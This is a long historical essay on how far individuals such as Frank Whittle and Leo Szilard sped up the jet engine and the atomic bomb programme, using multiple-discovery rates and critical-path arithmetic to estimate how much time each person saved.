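# What Exceptional Individuals Add to Technology Projects: Insight, Calculation, Persistence, Advocacy and Management

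## Five kinds of contribution and how to tell whether one saved time

Histories of technology tend to credit each large step to one person, such as the telephone to Alexander Graham Bell, the electric light to Thomas Edison and the jet engine to Frank Whittle. This credit usually implies that the invention would have come later without that person, perhaps by years. Scholars have disagreed about such claims for some two centuries. A heroic theory attributes the great advances in science and invention to a few exceptional minds. An environmental theory attributes them mainly to the knowledge, tools and needs of the period, so that someone else would have produced much the same thing if the famous inventor had died in childhood. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, thought the two theories conflict only when their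 defenders push them to extremes. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do so.

The term "exceptional individual" covers people who did quite different things, such as having the idea, doing the calculations or getting the money. These contributions may not all benefit equally from greater intelligence per mind, meaning the reasoning ability of one person or one AI system, as distinct from how many there are or how fast they run. A more intelligent engineer may well find a better design, but it is much less clear that the same engineer would get a quicker reply from a ministry.

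Five kinds of contribution recur in accounts of people who hastened a technology:

- Conceptual insight is a new idea that makes a workable design or proof visible. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce each saw how to make a whole electronic circuit in a single piece of semiconductor.
- Calculation throughput is how much numerical or logical work people or machines get through per unit of time. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier worked out by hand, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where astronomers should look for Neptune.
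- Persistence means continuing to work on an idea after officials or firms have refused it, as Whittle did with the jet engine.
- Advocacy means persuading those who control money and authority to start, enlarge or redirect a project. Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to take uranium research seriously.
- Project management means dividing work, choosing people and contractors, setting deadlines and settling disputes until the thing works. Hyman Rickover did this for the first nuclear submarine.

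Status and institutional position belong on a separate list. Status is the reputation that makes others listen before they have checked the argument. An institutional position is an office that carries the right to decide, spend, hire or command. Both matter most in dealings with a gatekeeper, a person or body whose consent a project needs. They do none of the project's design, calculation or scheduling, but they affect how a contribution is received and used. A letter about uranium contains the same physics whether Einstein signs it or a graduate student does. Biographies seldom separate ability from standing, because their subjects usually had both, and the standing often grew out of the ability. Experimenters can separate them, for instance by sending reviewers the same manuscript under different names, but historians have to rely on the record.

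### Dating what did not happen

Acceleration is the time between the date a technology arrived and the later date it would have arrived without a given person:

acceleration = (date without the person) − (actual date)

The actual date is in the archives, at least roughly. The other date is counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened without one person's contribution. Estimating it also requires deciding exactly what to remove. Taking Einstein's signature off a letter is a much smaller change than taking Einstein out of physics, and the two could give very different dates.

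The best evidence for when a result would have arrived without a particular person comes from rivals. If somebody else independently reached the same result eighteen months later, the first person probably saved no more than eighteen months. In famous cases, the time saved can be surprisingly short. Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, beating Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* For the periodic table of the elements, Scerri (2015), in *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery*, counts at least six discoverers within about seven years. On those dates, chemistry would have waited a few years at most without Dmitri Mendeleev, the discoverer most people know.

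Rivals' dates often need adjusting, however. A rival who borrowed from the leader's work will finish too early to show how long the work would have taken without the leader. David Hilbert came within days of Einstein in the race for the final equations of general relativity in 1915, but he was building on ideas Einstein had been publishing since 1907, so the small gap between them applies only to the last step. Leaving out a rival who gave up on hearing of the leader's success causes the opposite error, so that rival's finishing date has to be estimated from how far the work had got. It also matters what the rival had produced by a given date. Gray's patent application shows that he had a telephone on paper, but not when he would have had a telephone service.

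Priority is a poor substitute for this kind of dating because it shows who came first but not by how much. Bell's lead of a few hours won him a patent that Bell Telephone and Western Union spent millions of dollars fighting over until 1879. A person can also be clearly first without speeding anything up. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries among his papers, where nobody knew of them, and others made them again after his death. Fame is an even worse substitute because it depends on whose name became attached to the discovery. Georges Lemaître derived what astronomers long called Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble did.

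The participants' own testimony needs caution too. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, readers can expect a priority dispute a few pages later. One of his examples is the surgeon William Halsted, whose admirer Harvey Cushing called him indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later in the same book, Halsted says in a letter that he anticipated a competitor's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

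### Multiple discovery

Two or more people often make the same discovery or invention independently at about the same time. Sociologists call this multiple discovery, and it has been the main argument for the environmental theory. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?". The list includes sunspots, which four observers found in 1611; oxygen, which Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both found; and natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at. Ogburn and Thomas conceded that one person's version was sometimes more complete than another's, but the length of the list suggested that once the preceding knowledge is in place, somebody will take the next step.

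Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a series on a University of Turku blog, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to be the work of one person. On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley draws a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies. Two or more teams reached almost all of them at nearly the same time, and the exceptions often came from an accident or experimental error. If so, even an invention reached by only one team is not reliable evidence of exceptional ability.

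A list of multiples shows that duplication happens, but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collected studies that try to measure the rate. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the typical respondent was halfway through their project, the risk per project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database before publication, and found that two or more teams had worked on 2.9% of proteins. The figure for American patents was far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

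Clancy then turns these rates into waiting times, which are needed to estimate acceleration. Suppose a researcher drops a project, and each year there is a constant chance h that somebody else completes it. The probability that nobody has done so after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/h years. With h at 2 to 3%, the probability that the idea is still missing after twenty years is between 54% and 67%, and the average wait is between 33 and 50 years. With h at 10%, the probability is 12% and the average wait is ten years.

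The 10% is Clancy's illustration of what an important idea might face, and nobody has measured it. There is some evidence that important ideas draw more competitors. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had solved collected 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. The assumption of a constant chance is less secure, because the chance may rise as surrounding knowledge grows or fall as a field moves on to something else. Still, the calculation partly reconciles Ogburn and Thomas with the low measured rates. When everyone can see that an idea is worth pursuing, one person's absence may cause little delay. Large accelerations are more likely for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people were working on them.

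Merton pointed out that histories of multiples record who succeeded but almost never how many others worked on the problem and failed. A discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people are working on it. If funders support a single team to avoid duplication, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable" for a time. The same reasoning should apply to secret military work, where governments restrict who may try.

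Political barriers have provided a few natural tests. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed around 1990, he took the problem to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that type, a gap that American mathematicians had left for decades.

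Some people have therefore searched for the opposite, discoveries that nobody else was near. Their candidates include general relativity, Claude Shannon's theory of information, Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity and Barbara McClintock's finding in the 1940s that some genes move about on the chromosome. A lone discovery is very hard to verify. Once a result is public, anyone capable of finding it learns of it and stops looking, so the lack of a second discoverer proves little. The clearest test comes when people ignore the first discovery. Mendel published his laws in the 1860s, and three botanists reported them again in 1900. His lead of more than thirty years is about as well attested as such leads get, but it hardly sped up genetics because so few people had used his work. Physicists took up general relativity at once, so estimates of how long they would have waited for it without Einstein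 remain guesses.

### The critical path

Even a well-dated contribution may not have brought the technology forward by the same amount. Every project has a critical path, the chain of steps that sets its finishing date, and speeding up any other step saves no time. Where the steps follow one another, simple arithmetic gives the saving. If a step takes up a share p of the total time, and somebody makes that step s times faster, the total falls to

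(1 − p) + p/s

of what it was. Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. As s grows without limit the expression approaches 1 − p, so a step that occupies a fifth of the schedule can never yield more than a fifth of the schedule, however brilliant the person who takes it over.

A hypothetical engine project needs 20 months of calculation, then 50 months of building and testing, then 30 months of waiting for official approvals, for a total of 100 months. If a gifted mathematician joins and does the calculations ten times faster, p is 0.2 and s is 10, so the project takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its original time, or 82 months. If an advocate joins instead and gets the approvals three times faster, p is 0.3 and s is 3, so the project takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of its original time, or 80 months. The advocate's smaller speedup saves two months more than the mathematician's, and as much as eliminating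 the calculation time entirely.

Suppose the project also needs a test site that takes 90 months to build, in parallel with the other work. The mathematician alone brings the finish forward from 100 months to 90, because the engine is ready at 82 months but the site is not ready until 90. The advocate alone also saves ten months. With both of them, the engine is ready at 62 months and the project still finishes at 90. Removing either one from this last case would not change the finishing date, so each has an acceleration of zero, although together they saved ten months. The sum can also be too large, because if a project needed both people in order to start, each can claim the entire saving. Individual accelerations therefore do not add up to a total that can be divided among the participants, although disputes about who "really" built something often assume that they do.

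The formula suits calculation and management best, since both mostly shorten steps already on the schedule. Insight can change the schedule itself. When nobody has a workable design, the time needed to find one is unknown, and a new idea may remove whole stages or make an impossible project possible. Persistence matters when the work would otherwise have stopped, since making the remaining steps faster would not restart it.

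### Separating the person from the post

Suppose the dates and the critical path both suggest that somebody saved time. It remains to ask how much of the saving came from ability and how much from office or reputation. Two questions help:

1. Would an equally able person without the post have achieved it?
2. Would an ordinary holder of the post have achieved it?

If an able outsider would have succeeded where an ordinary office-holder would have failed, ability was scarce, and a more intelligent person might have done better still. If the outsider would have failed where any competent office-holder would have succeeded, the achievement depended mostly on the office. If both would have failed, it required a particular person in a particular office, and extra intelligence would have helped little until the person who had it was appointed. If either would have succeeded, the person who did the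 work probably didn't speed up the project much.

Rivals can also help answer the first question, if they lacked the person's standing. Wallace was a travelling collector with little of Darwin's reputation, but he also reached natural selection, so the insight did not depend on reputation, though Darwin's name may have helped its reception. For the second question, the comparison is with predecessors and successors in the same office, or with people who held similar offices elsewhere. If the person had status rather than a post, the comparisons are with someone equally able but unknown and with someone equally famous but less able. These comparisons are harder when ability won the person the post, because removing the post also removes something that ability had earned. The order of events helps here, since an office given as a reward for the achievement cannot have helped to produce it.

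## Frank Whittle and the jet engine: persistence against official neglect

Frank Whittle (1907–1996) was a Royal Air Force officer who applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930, at the age of 22. The engine first flew in May 1941. In the popular account, the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, and the engine makers all refused to help him, and he carried on alone until the engine worked. Military History Matters' *Jet Man* (2021), a review of a recent biography, repeats this account and says the ministry rejected his ideas "virtually out of hand". If this is right, official refusal delayed Britain's jet engine by years, and the delay would have been longer without Whittle's persistence.

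### The idea and the standard objection

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas expands through a turbine, a bladed wheel that drives the compressor. Engineers in the 1920s expected to take any spare power from a rotating shaft, which in an aircraft would turn a propeller. Whittle's idea was for the turbine to take only the power the compressor needed, so that the gas would still rush out backwards as a jet. Maxime Guillaume, a Frenchman, had patented a similar engine in 1921, but nobody could have built it with the technology of the day.

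The main argument against gas turbines concerned heat. Metals could stand only a limited temperature, so the hot gas could deliver only somewhat more work than the compressor consumed, and losses in the two machines would eat up the difference. Whittle, in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, a lecture he gave in October 1945, said that people took the poor efficiencies of existing compressors and turbines for granted, while he was convinced that engineers could greatly improve them. He also gave three reasons why a jet aircraft was an easier case than other uses of the gas turbine:

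- The air at high altitude is cold, which improves the ratio of work gained to work spent for a given maximum temperature.
- The aircraft's forward speed rams air into the engine, so part of the compression comes at high efficiency.
- The turbine has only to drive the compressor, so turbine losses affect only part of the expansion.

Suppose a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work, and a perfect turbine could extract 200 from the hot gas. If both machines are 65% efficient, the compressor needs 154 units and the turbine delivers 130, so the engine cannot keep itself turning. If both are 80% efficient, the compressor needs 125 and the turbine delivers 160, which leaves 35 for a propeller. In a jet engine, the turbine would use 156 of the gas's 200 units to produce the 125 the compressor needs, leaving 44 for the nozzle. A nozzle that is 90% efficient turns these into about 39 units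 of kinetic energy in the jet. In the stratosphere, where the air is about a quarter colder on the absolute scale, the same compression takes a quarter less work, and the jet gets about 75 units.

The result depends heavily on the efficiencies. Whittle assumed 80% for his compressor when the general view was that he would be lucky to get 65%. The objection was therefore sound for the machines of 1930, and his answer relied partly on machines he would have to design himself.

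### Where the 136 months went

It took 136 months to get from the patent application to the first flight. They divide roughly as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | January 1930 – May 1935 | 64 | 47% |
| Raising money | May 1935 – March 1936 | 10 | 7% |
| Building, up to the first run | March 1936 – April 1937 | 13 | 10% |
| Developing, up to the first flight | April 1937 – May 1941 | 49 | 36% |

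A much abler designer could have shortened the last two stages, which took 62 of the 136 months, or 46%. By the critical path formula, doing that work twice as fast would have cut the total to 105 months, and ten times as fast to about 80. The total could not have fallen below 74 months, however fast the designer, because nobody was building anything before March 1936.

These savings are overestimated, because much of the 62 months went on things a designer could not speed up. Power Jets, the company that investors formed in 1936 to develop the engine, started with £2,000. Whittle had meant to test the compressor, combustion chamber and turbine separately, but this looked slow and expensive, so the team built a complete engine instead. It first ran on April 12, 1937, and repeatedly accelerated out of control, sending people nearby running. The compressor performed far below expectations and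 the fuel burned badly. The faults were hard to separate because air from the compressor disturbed the combustion. The engine never exceeded 13,600 revolutions per minute that summer, against a design speed of 17,750. The firm that owned the factory then limited tests to 12,000 for safety, and the team had to look for another site.

Other people solved some of the engine's problems. Nahum's thesis on the British aircraft industry, *World War to Cold War* (2002), credits Isaac Lubbock of the oil company Shell with developing the combustion chamber that finally burned the fuel steadily. A new nickel alloy from the Mond Nickel company fixed the turbine blades, which had kept failing, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Frank Whittle*. The flight also needed an aeroplane, which the ministry did not order from the Gloster company until 1939.

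Design ability did save time in places. *Frank Whittle*, a memorial tribute by a fellow engineer (Coar, 2002), describes how tests showed that the turbine, designed by a specialist firm, was inefficient, and how Whittle solved the problem by giving the firm new aerodynamics. Whittle also made mistakes that a better designer might have avoided, such as an unorthodox bladeless turbine nozzle that he later said he was not very proud of. If design and diagnosis took up half of the 62 months, which is only a guess, a designer ten times as fast would have saved 28 months. Halving the dormant period would have saved 32 months.

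Whittle spent part of the dormant period on an RAF engineering course and then at Cambridge, where he learned much of the aerodynamics he later used on the engine. Compressors and alloys also improved during this time. A project begun in 1930 would probably have needed more than 62 months of building and development, so the refusals delayed the engine by less than the full 64 months.

### Who revived the project

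Whittle persisted at first, approaching several firms during 1930 after the Air Ministry turned him down, but he had no success. Most of the firms shared the ministry's opinion, and the industrial depression made it a bad time to propose anything expensive. One turbine maker, British Thomson-Houston, estimated that trying out the engine would cost £60,000 and would not risk the money.

After that, Whittle wrote, he "gave up hope" of ever getting the engine to a practical stage, although he went on doing calculations from time to time. In January 1935 he let the patent lapse when a £5 renewal fee fell due. The project restarted that May, when two former RAF officers, Rolf Dudley Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, approached him. Williams had shared lodgings with Whittle when both were cadets, and he and Tinling were now in business selling a cigarette vending machine. Whittle thought them extremely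 optimistic, but agreed to co-operate because there was "just a bare chance" that something might come of it.

Other people then made the case for the engine. Tinling's father introduced the partners to Mogens Bramson, a consulting engineer, who wrote a favourable report and took the scheme to the investment bank O. T. Falk. Lancelot Law Whyte, who handled technical ventures at the bank, had trained as a physicist and was won over by the simplicity of an engine that would give "2,000 h.p. with one moving part". When Whyte needed a supporting opinion for investors, he got one from Sir Henry Tizard, the scientist whom the Air Ministry trusted most on defence and whose opinion would carry more weight than Bramson's. Tizard wrote in June 1937 that success was uncertain but that this was "a better gamble than many I know of". Nahum found that the bank relied heavily on this letter when it approached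 possible investors.

The 64 months ended because two acquaintances turned up, and Whittle might never have restarted the work on his own. His ability also mattered a lot, since it impressed Whyte and Tizard and was presumably why Williams remembered him. But he had been just as able in 1932, when nobody was advocating the engine to people with money. His persistence is much easier to see after the work resumed, when he kept going through two years of disappointing tests and chronic shortages of money, and eventually through two breakdowns.

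### How much the Air Ministry neglected him

The evidence of official neglect begins in late 1929, when Whittle's commanding officer arranged for him to explain his idea at the ministry. One of the officials he met was A. A. Griffith, a leading government scientist who in 1926 had proposed his own gas turbine to drive a propeller. Griffith found an error in Whittle's calculations and thought the jet an inefficient way to use the power. The ministry then wrote that the scheme was impracticable because no existing material could withstand the heat and stress. It took no official interest in the patent, and so did not keep it secret. *Dr. Griffiths and Sir Frank Whittle*, a letter by the engineering writer John Mortimer published by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, reports that a junior air minister was still saying in 1934 that research gave "no indication that this method can be a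 serious competitor" to the propeller.

Nahum offers a more charitable explanation than jealousy for Griffith's judgement, although Griffith was a gatekeeper with a rival design. He notes that very few junior officers would have got such a hearing, and that the ministry predicted in its letter that the gas turbine would "almost certainly be developed into a successful engine" once compressors and turbines had improved. Correct calculations might have made a better impression, but the necessary alloys would still have been missing. Nor were British officials unusually timid. In 1938, when a German official tried to interest the engine maker Daimler-Benz in gas turbines, its head of development replied that the time was not ripe.

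The RAF also helped Whittle a good deal. The Air Ministry had stopped sending officers to Cambridge for engineering degrees, but made an exception for him in 1934. This rewarded his results on the RAF's engineering course, so it is evidence that the service valued him, but little evidence of what it thought of the jet. The help after 1935 did support his work on the jet. When he finished his degree, the ministry let him stay another year, officially for postgraduate work, which Whittle called "really a device" to let him carry on with the engine. It then put him on its Special Duty List, which freed him from ordinary postings. It also held shares in Power Jets from the start, through a trust that took a quarter of Whittle's own interest.

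The agreement that set up the company limited Whittle to six hours of work for it a week. Coar treats this as a severe handicap. Nahum regards it as a fiction that let the ministry avoid admitting it had lent an officer full time to a private firm, and Whittle's postings support Nahum's view. Whittle's rank gave him no authority over money or contractors, but his post paid him for years while he worked on the engine. The company, with £2,000, could not have done so, and an equally able civilian would have had to find a salary elsewhere.

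Money came more slowly. In July 1937 the ministry's deputy director of scientific research proposed paying up to £10,000, but the ministry cut this to £5,000. The bank had raised only about £5,000 in share capital by then. A twenty-minute run on June 30, 1939, convinced the director of scientific research that the engine could be made to work in an aircraft, and from the next day the state paid all of Power Jets' costs. By the end of 1943 it had paid about £1.3 million, more than sixty times what private investors had put in.

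On this evidence, the charge of neglect is fair for 1930 to 1935, partly fair for the two years after the first run, and wrong after that. Cambridge University Engineering Department reports that Whittle felt he could have supplied jet aircraft for the Battle of Britain in summer 1940 if he had been backed earlier. This seems unlikely. Britain's first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, entered service about three years after the country's first jet flight. At that pace, squadrons could have had jets in 1940 only if the first flight had come in about summer 1937. The project would have had to recover some 46 of the 64 months it lay dormant, without losing any of them to the poorer alloys and compressors available earlier. Nahum thinks that even in 1939 the metallurgy, machining and theory were barely good enough.

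### How much time Whittle saved

The best-known assessment of Whittle's contribution comes from Lord Kings Norton, who had run the wartime jet programme for the Ministry of Aircraft Production under his earlier name, Harold Roxbee Cox. In September 1947 the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors asked him to assess Whittle's work. In his reply, which he reprinted in full in *A Wrack Behind*, he distinguished between having an idea, the technical and executive ability to realise it, and the tenacity to see it through against discouraging opposition, and he credited Whittle with all three. He wrote that jet engines would have come without Whittle, but "much later", and that Whittle's work had given Britain a technical lead of at least two years.

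Kings Norton knew the programme as well as anyone, but he was hardly neutral. He called Whittle a friend, he was writing to a body deciding whether to give Whittle money, and the programme he was praising had been his own. Whittle later received £100,000, tax free. The two years are also a lead over other countries, which doesn't show how much Whittle sped up development, since slow rivals could also explain it.

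Germany made the first jet flight. Hans von Ohain, a young physicist from Göttingen, began work on a jet engine in 1934, and the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel hired him. Their aircraft flew on August 27, 1939, more than twenty months before Whittle's. The world's first jet flight would therefore have taken place on the same day even if Whittle had dropped the project in 1935.

It is less certain that von Ohain had the idea independently. Whittle's patent became public in April 1931, and the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and passed them to research institutes and manufacturers, according to Cambridge University Engineering Department's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*. Mortimer, in *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, thinks the patent must have been widely discussed in Göttingen when von Ohain was a student there. He has evidence that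 von Ohain could have seen it, but not that he did. If von Ohain did borrow the idea, his flight is no test of Whittle's insight, but it still shows that the German engine did not depend on anything Whittle did after 1931.

Several other people had similar ideas. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) reports that by 1935 three men in Britain, Germany and the United States had concluded that aircraft needed a new type of engine. Budrass's *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons* (2018) summarises the historian Edward Constant's theory of why there were so few of them. Aerodynamic research had suggested by 1930 that propellers would fail at very high speeds, but they still worked well at the speeds of the day. According to the theory, only people who knew the aerodynamics and stood outside the engine industry had reason to act on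 a failure that nobody had yet seen.

Within Britain, the nearest rival was the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation research centre at Farnborough. It developed Griffith's ideas with the engineering firm Metropolitan-Vickers, and their jet engine, the F.2, flew in November 1943, thirty months after Whittle's. That gap is only a rough measure of the difference Whittle made. Kings Norton wrote that the RAE team had been working on a propeller engine and changed to a jet because of Whittle's success, so without him the F.2 would have flown later. But the RAE also held back its own engine to help Power Jets, and might otherwise have had it flying earlier.

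Nahum suggests another way to estimate when Britain would have flown a jet without Whittle. In May 1942 British reconnaissance photographed a German jet fighter, and he supposes that Britain would then have started a crash programme if it had had no jet of its own. De Havilland began studying jet engines in early 1941, and its engine first flew in March 1943, a little over two years later, even with full access to Power Jets' results. A similar programme from May 1942 would therefore have produced a flight in about the summer of 1944, some three years after Whittle's. The two methods suggest that Britain got its first jet flight two and a half to three years sooner because of Whittle. The estimate is rough, and it covers everything he contributed after the patent, his ability as a designer as well as his persistence.

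### The case for industry and government research

The historian Hermione Giffard has argued that the attention to inventors is misplaced. Her 2011 thesis and 2016 book start from the production of jet engines and work back to their invention. In a review of the book, also titled *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Russell explains that Giffard credits production engineers with turning a novelty into a usable machine. Giffard's thesis, as Mortimer quotes it, concludes that the work of Whittle and von Ohain "failed to have lasting consequences", and that Griffith and the RAE did more to shape the future of the jet.

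Her argument is strongest for the engines that went into service. The main German production engine came from Junkers, an established manufacturer, and the engine von Ohain designed for production never reached production. After the war, British manufacturers moved towards engines with Griffith's type of compressor, in which air flows straight along the shaft through rows of small blades. Whittle's compressor instead flung the air outwards from a single spinning wheel.

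Mortimer replied that Giffard had begun her account in 1936 and so left out the years in which Whittle had the idea and the RAE's expert dismissed it. He argued that Power Jets prompted the RAE to start serious work on gas turbines in 1937, and that the RAE did not decide in favour of a jet until 1939. A reader of the same magazine objected, in IMechE's *Hermione Giffard's thesis*, that the RAE had begun research on Griffith's compressors in 1926, before Whittle had written anything. Feilden (2016), in *The contributions of Power Jets Ltd to jet propulsion*, also traces two separate British lines of work, one from Griffith in 1926 and one from Whittle in 1928, although, as a former Power Jets engineer, he might have been expected to favour Whittle.

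This quarrel is largely about how to judge importance. Griffith's compressor mattered more to later engines, but it did not get a British jet into the air in 1941. Mortimer's claim about timing is better supported, because Kings Norton, who had supervised both teams, also wrote that Whittle's success had turned the RAE towards jets.

A separate objection concerns Giffard's treatment of Germany. She describes the German jets as cheap substitutes that a desperate country could build with unskilled and forced labour. The Junkers engine ran for 25 hours between overhauls, compared with 150 for the British Welland. Budrass, a German historian, answers that she ignores most of the German research. In 1939 the German air ministry planned to spend about £2.27 million on jets and rockets over the following two years, more than Power Jets received from the British state in nearly five. He argues that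 the Junkers engine's short life was tolerable because German fighters were being lost or wrecked so quickly and the Luftwaffe had plenty of spare engines. By the end of the war Germany had built almost 6,500 jet engines and Britain 745. If he is right, German progress depended far more on large firms and early state money than on von Ohain. That would support Giffard's general point about industry but undermine her account of Germany.

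### Why Power Jets lost production

Power Jets had no factory that could make engines in quantity, so in 1940 the Air Ministry brought in the Rover car company to produce the W.2, a larger version of Whittle's engine for the Meteor. The W.2 had never run. Feilden later told Nahum that Rover had been sold "a pig in a poke", since it received an aerodynamic scheme that was not quite right and little finished mechanical design. Rover's engineers had to solve problems as they went, and naturally began to regard some of the results as their own. Power Jets suspected Rover of trying to acquire postwar commercial rights.

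The worst dispute was over the shape of the engine. Whittle's design reversed the airflow twice between the compressor and the turbine, which kept the shaft short but wasted power and required very skilled sheet-metal work. Adrian Lombard, a Rover engineer, designed a version with straight-through airflow. Rover developed it in secret, with encouragement from the ministry's engine department, and Power Jets was furious when it found out in early 1942. McCutcheon (2025), in *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1*, notes that Whittle considered Rover's changes unsound and of poor quality, but Lombard's version turned out well. When Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet factory in early 1943, it built only a few engines to Whittle's layout before changing to Lombard's, which raised the Meteor's speed from 415 to 470 miles per hour.

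Coar blames the delay on Rover, which had no experience developing aircraft engines and would not take Whittle's advice. Nahum attributes more of it to Power Jets. Whyte, the only director experienced enough to deal with officials as an equal, resigned in July 1941 after falling out with Whittle, and his successors kept up a long campaign of complaint. Feilden admired Whittle but recalled that "you couldn't change a split-pin without asking him". Such close control may have worked for a single experimental engine, but it was poorly suited to production by another company.

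The United States offers a rough comparison. In October 1941 Britain sent General Electric one of Whittle's engines and the drawings for the W.2B, a revised W.2. General Electric had a reliable engine before Power Jets did, and for a time it shipped compressor wheels to Britain, where the local ones were bursting. The company already knew how to make heat-resistant turbine parts, and Jones (2013), in *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*, adds that Whittle's relationship with it seems to have been quite different from his relationship with Rover. General Electric's faster progress may have come from manufacturing skill, good relations or both, but it suggests that Whittle's design was not the only thing holding up the British engine.

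In December 1942 the ministry considered putting Power Jets under Rolls-Royce. Whittle wanted to be chief engineer of the combined organisation, but the ministry's chief executive did not think he could place Rolls-Royce under Whittle's orders. In 1944 the government nationalised Power Jets instead, for £135,500, on the grounds that the public had paid for almost all of the company's work. Whittle had already given up his own financial interest. Coleman (2003), in *The Papers of Sir Frank Whittle*, sees some justice in the claim that nationalisation set back the British jet industry, because it broke up a talented team and ended its work on more advanced engines. Whittle still hoped that the state company would design engines and hand them to manufacturers to build. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland refused to work that way, and by then they hardly needed the state company's designs. In October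 1944 Rolls-Royce ran the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world, six months after starting work on it.

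## Szilard, Einstein, Oliphant and Bush: advocacy for the atomic bomb

Williams, Whyte and Tizard, rather than Whittle, did most of the persuading that raised money for his engine. The American atomic bomb depended even more on advocates, and the records often show the exact day when one of them spoke to the next. Their message was that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might build one first. Different people brought this message to Washington several times between 1939 and 1941, and officials mostly set it aside. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) repeats the popular but mistaken account that a single letter, signed by Albert Einstein in 1939, moved President Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

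### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin in 1933 and settled in London. That September he read that Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the industrial use of atomic energy as moonshine. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he saw how it might work. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the Admiralty, because an inventor could keep a British patent secret only by giving it to the government.

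Szilard correctly saw that neutrons could carry the reaction, that the material would have to exceed a certain size, and that the result might be a violent explosion. In an early version he listed uranium among the elements that might release energy by breaking up. But nobody yet knew of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large fragments, and Szilard did not predict it. His favourite candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. He also relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons.

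Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks officials had good reason to doubt Szilard's claims. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard was describing what would follow if a certain kind of nuclear reaction existed, though no experiment had shown that it did. He called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thought the British authorities had been patient to keep the patent secret at all. Physicists were not enthusiastic either. Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though a physicist in Russia might get all the money he needed. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to find £2,000 for Szilard to test the elements one by one.

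The £2,000 might not have sped up the discovery of fission anyway. Wellerstein notes that Szilard was not an especially clever experimenter and planned to start with the wrong elements. By 1935 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced fission without recognising it.

Szilard kept at the idea for five years. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Early in January he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and on January 26 he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. On March 3, 1939, in an afternoon's work at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. But Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, had independently thought of the same experiment, and Frédéric Joliot's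 group in Paris published the result on March 18. Although Szilard had the idea years before the others, he had the evidence at most about two weeks before them.

Szilard also asked physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, so that Germany would not learn from their work. Those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed for a time, but Joliot refused and published. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that Joliot's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

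### The letter that Einstein signed

By July 1939 Szilard's calculations suggested that uranium and graphite together could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi was unenthusiastic and away for the summer, and the head of physics at Columbia thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn. The US Navy had also shown little interest. Fermi had briefed a Navy committee that spring, a few months after winning the Nobel Prize, and one of the Navy's advisers had then telephoned another physicist to ask who Fermi was.

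Einstein's contribution to the letter to Roosevelt was mainly his famous name. Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner drove out to Long Island, originally to ask him to warn the Belgians, who controlled large uranium deposits in the Congo. Einstein had not heard of a nuclear chain reaction until his visitors explained it, but he grasped the implications at once. Szilard then met Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt and offered to deliver a letter to him in person. Szilard drafted a long version and a short one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated August 2.

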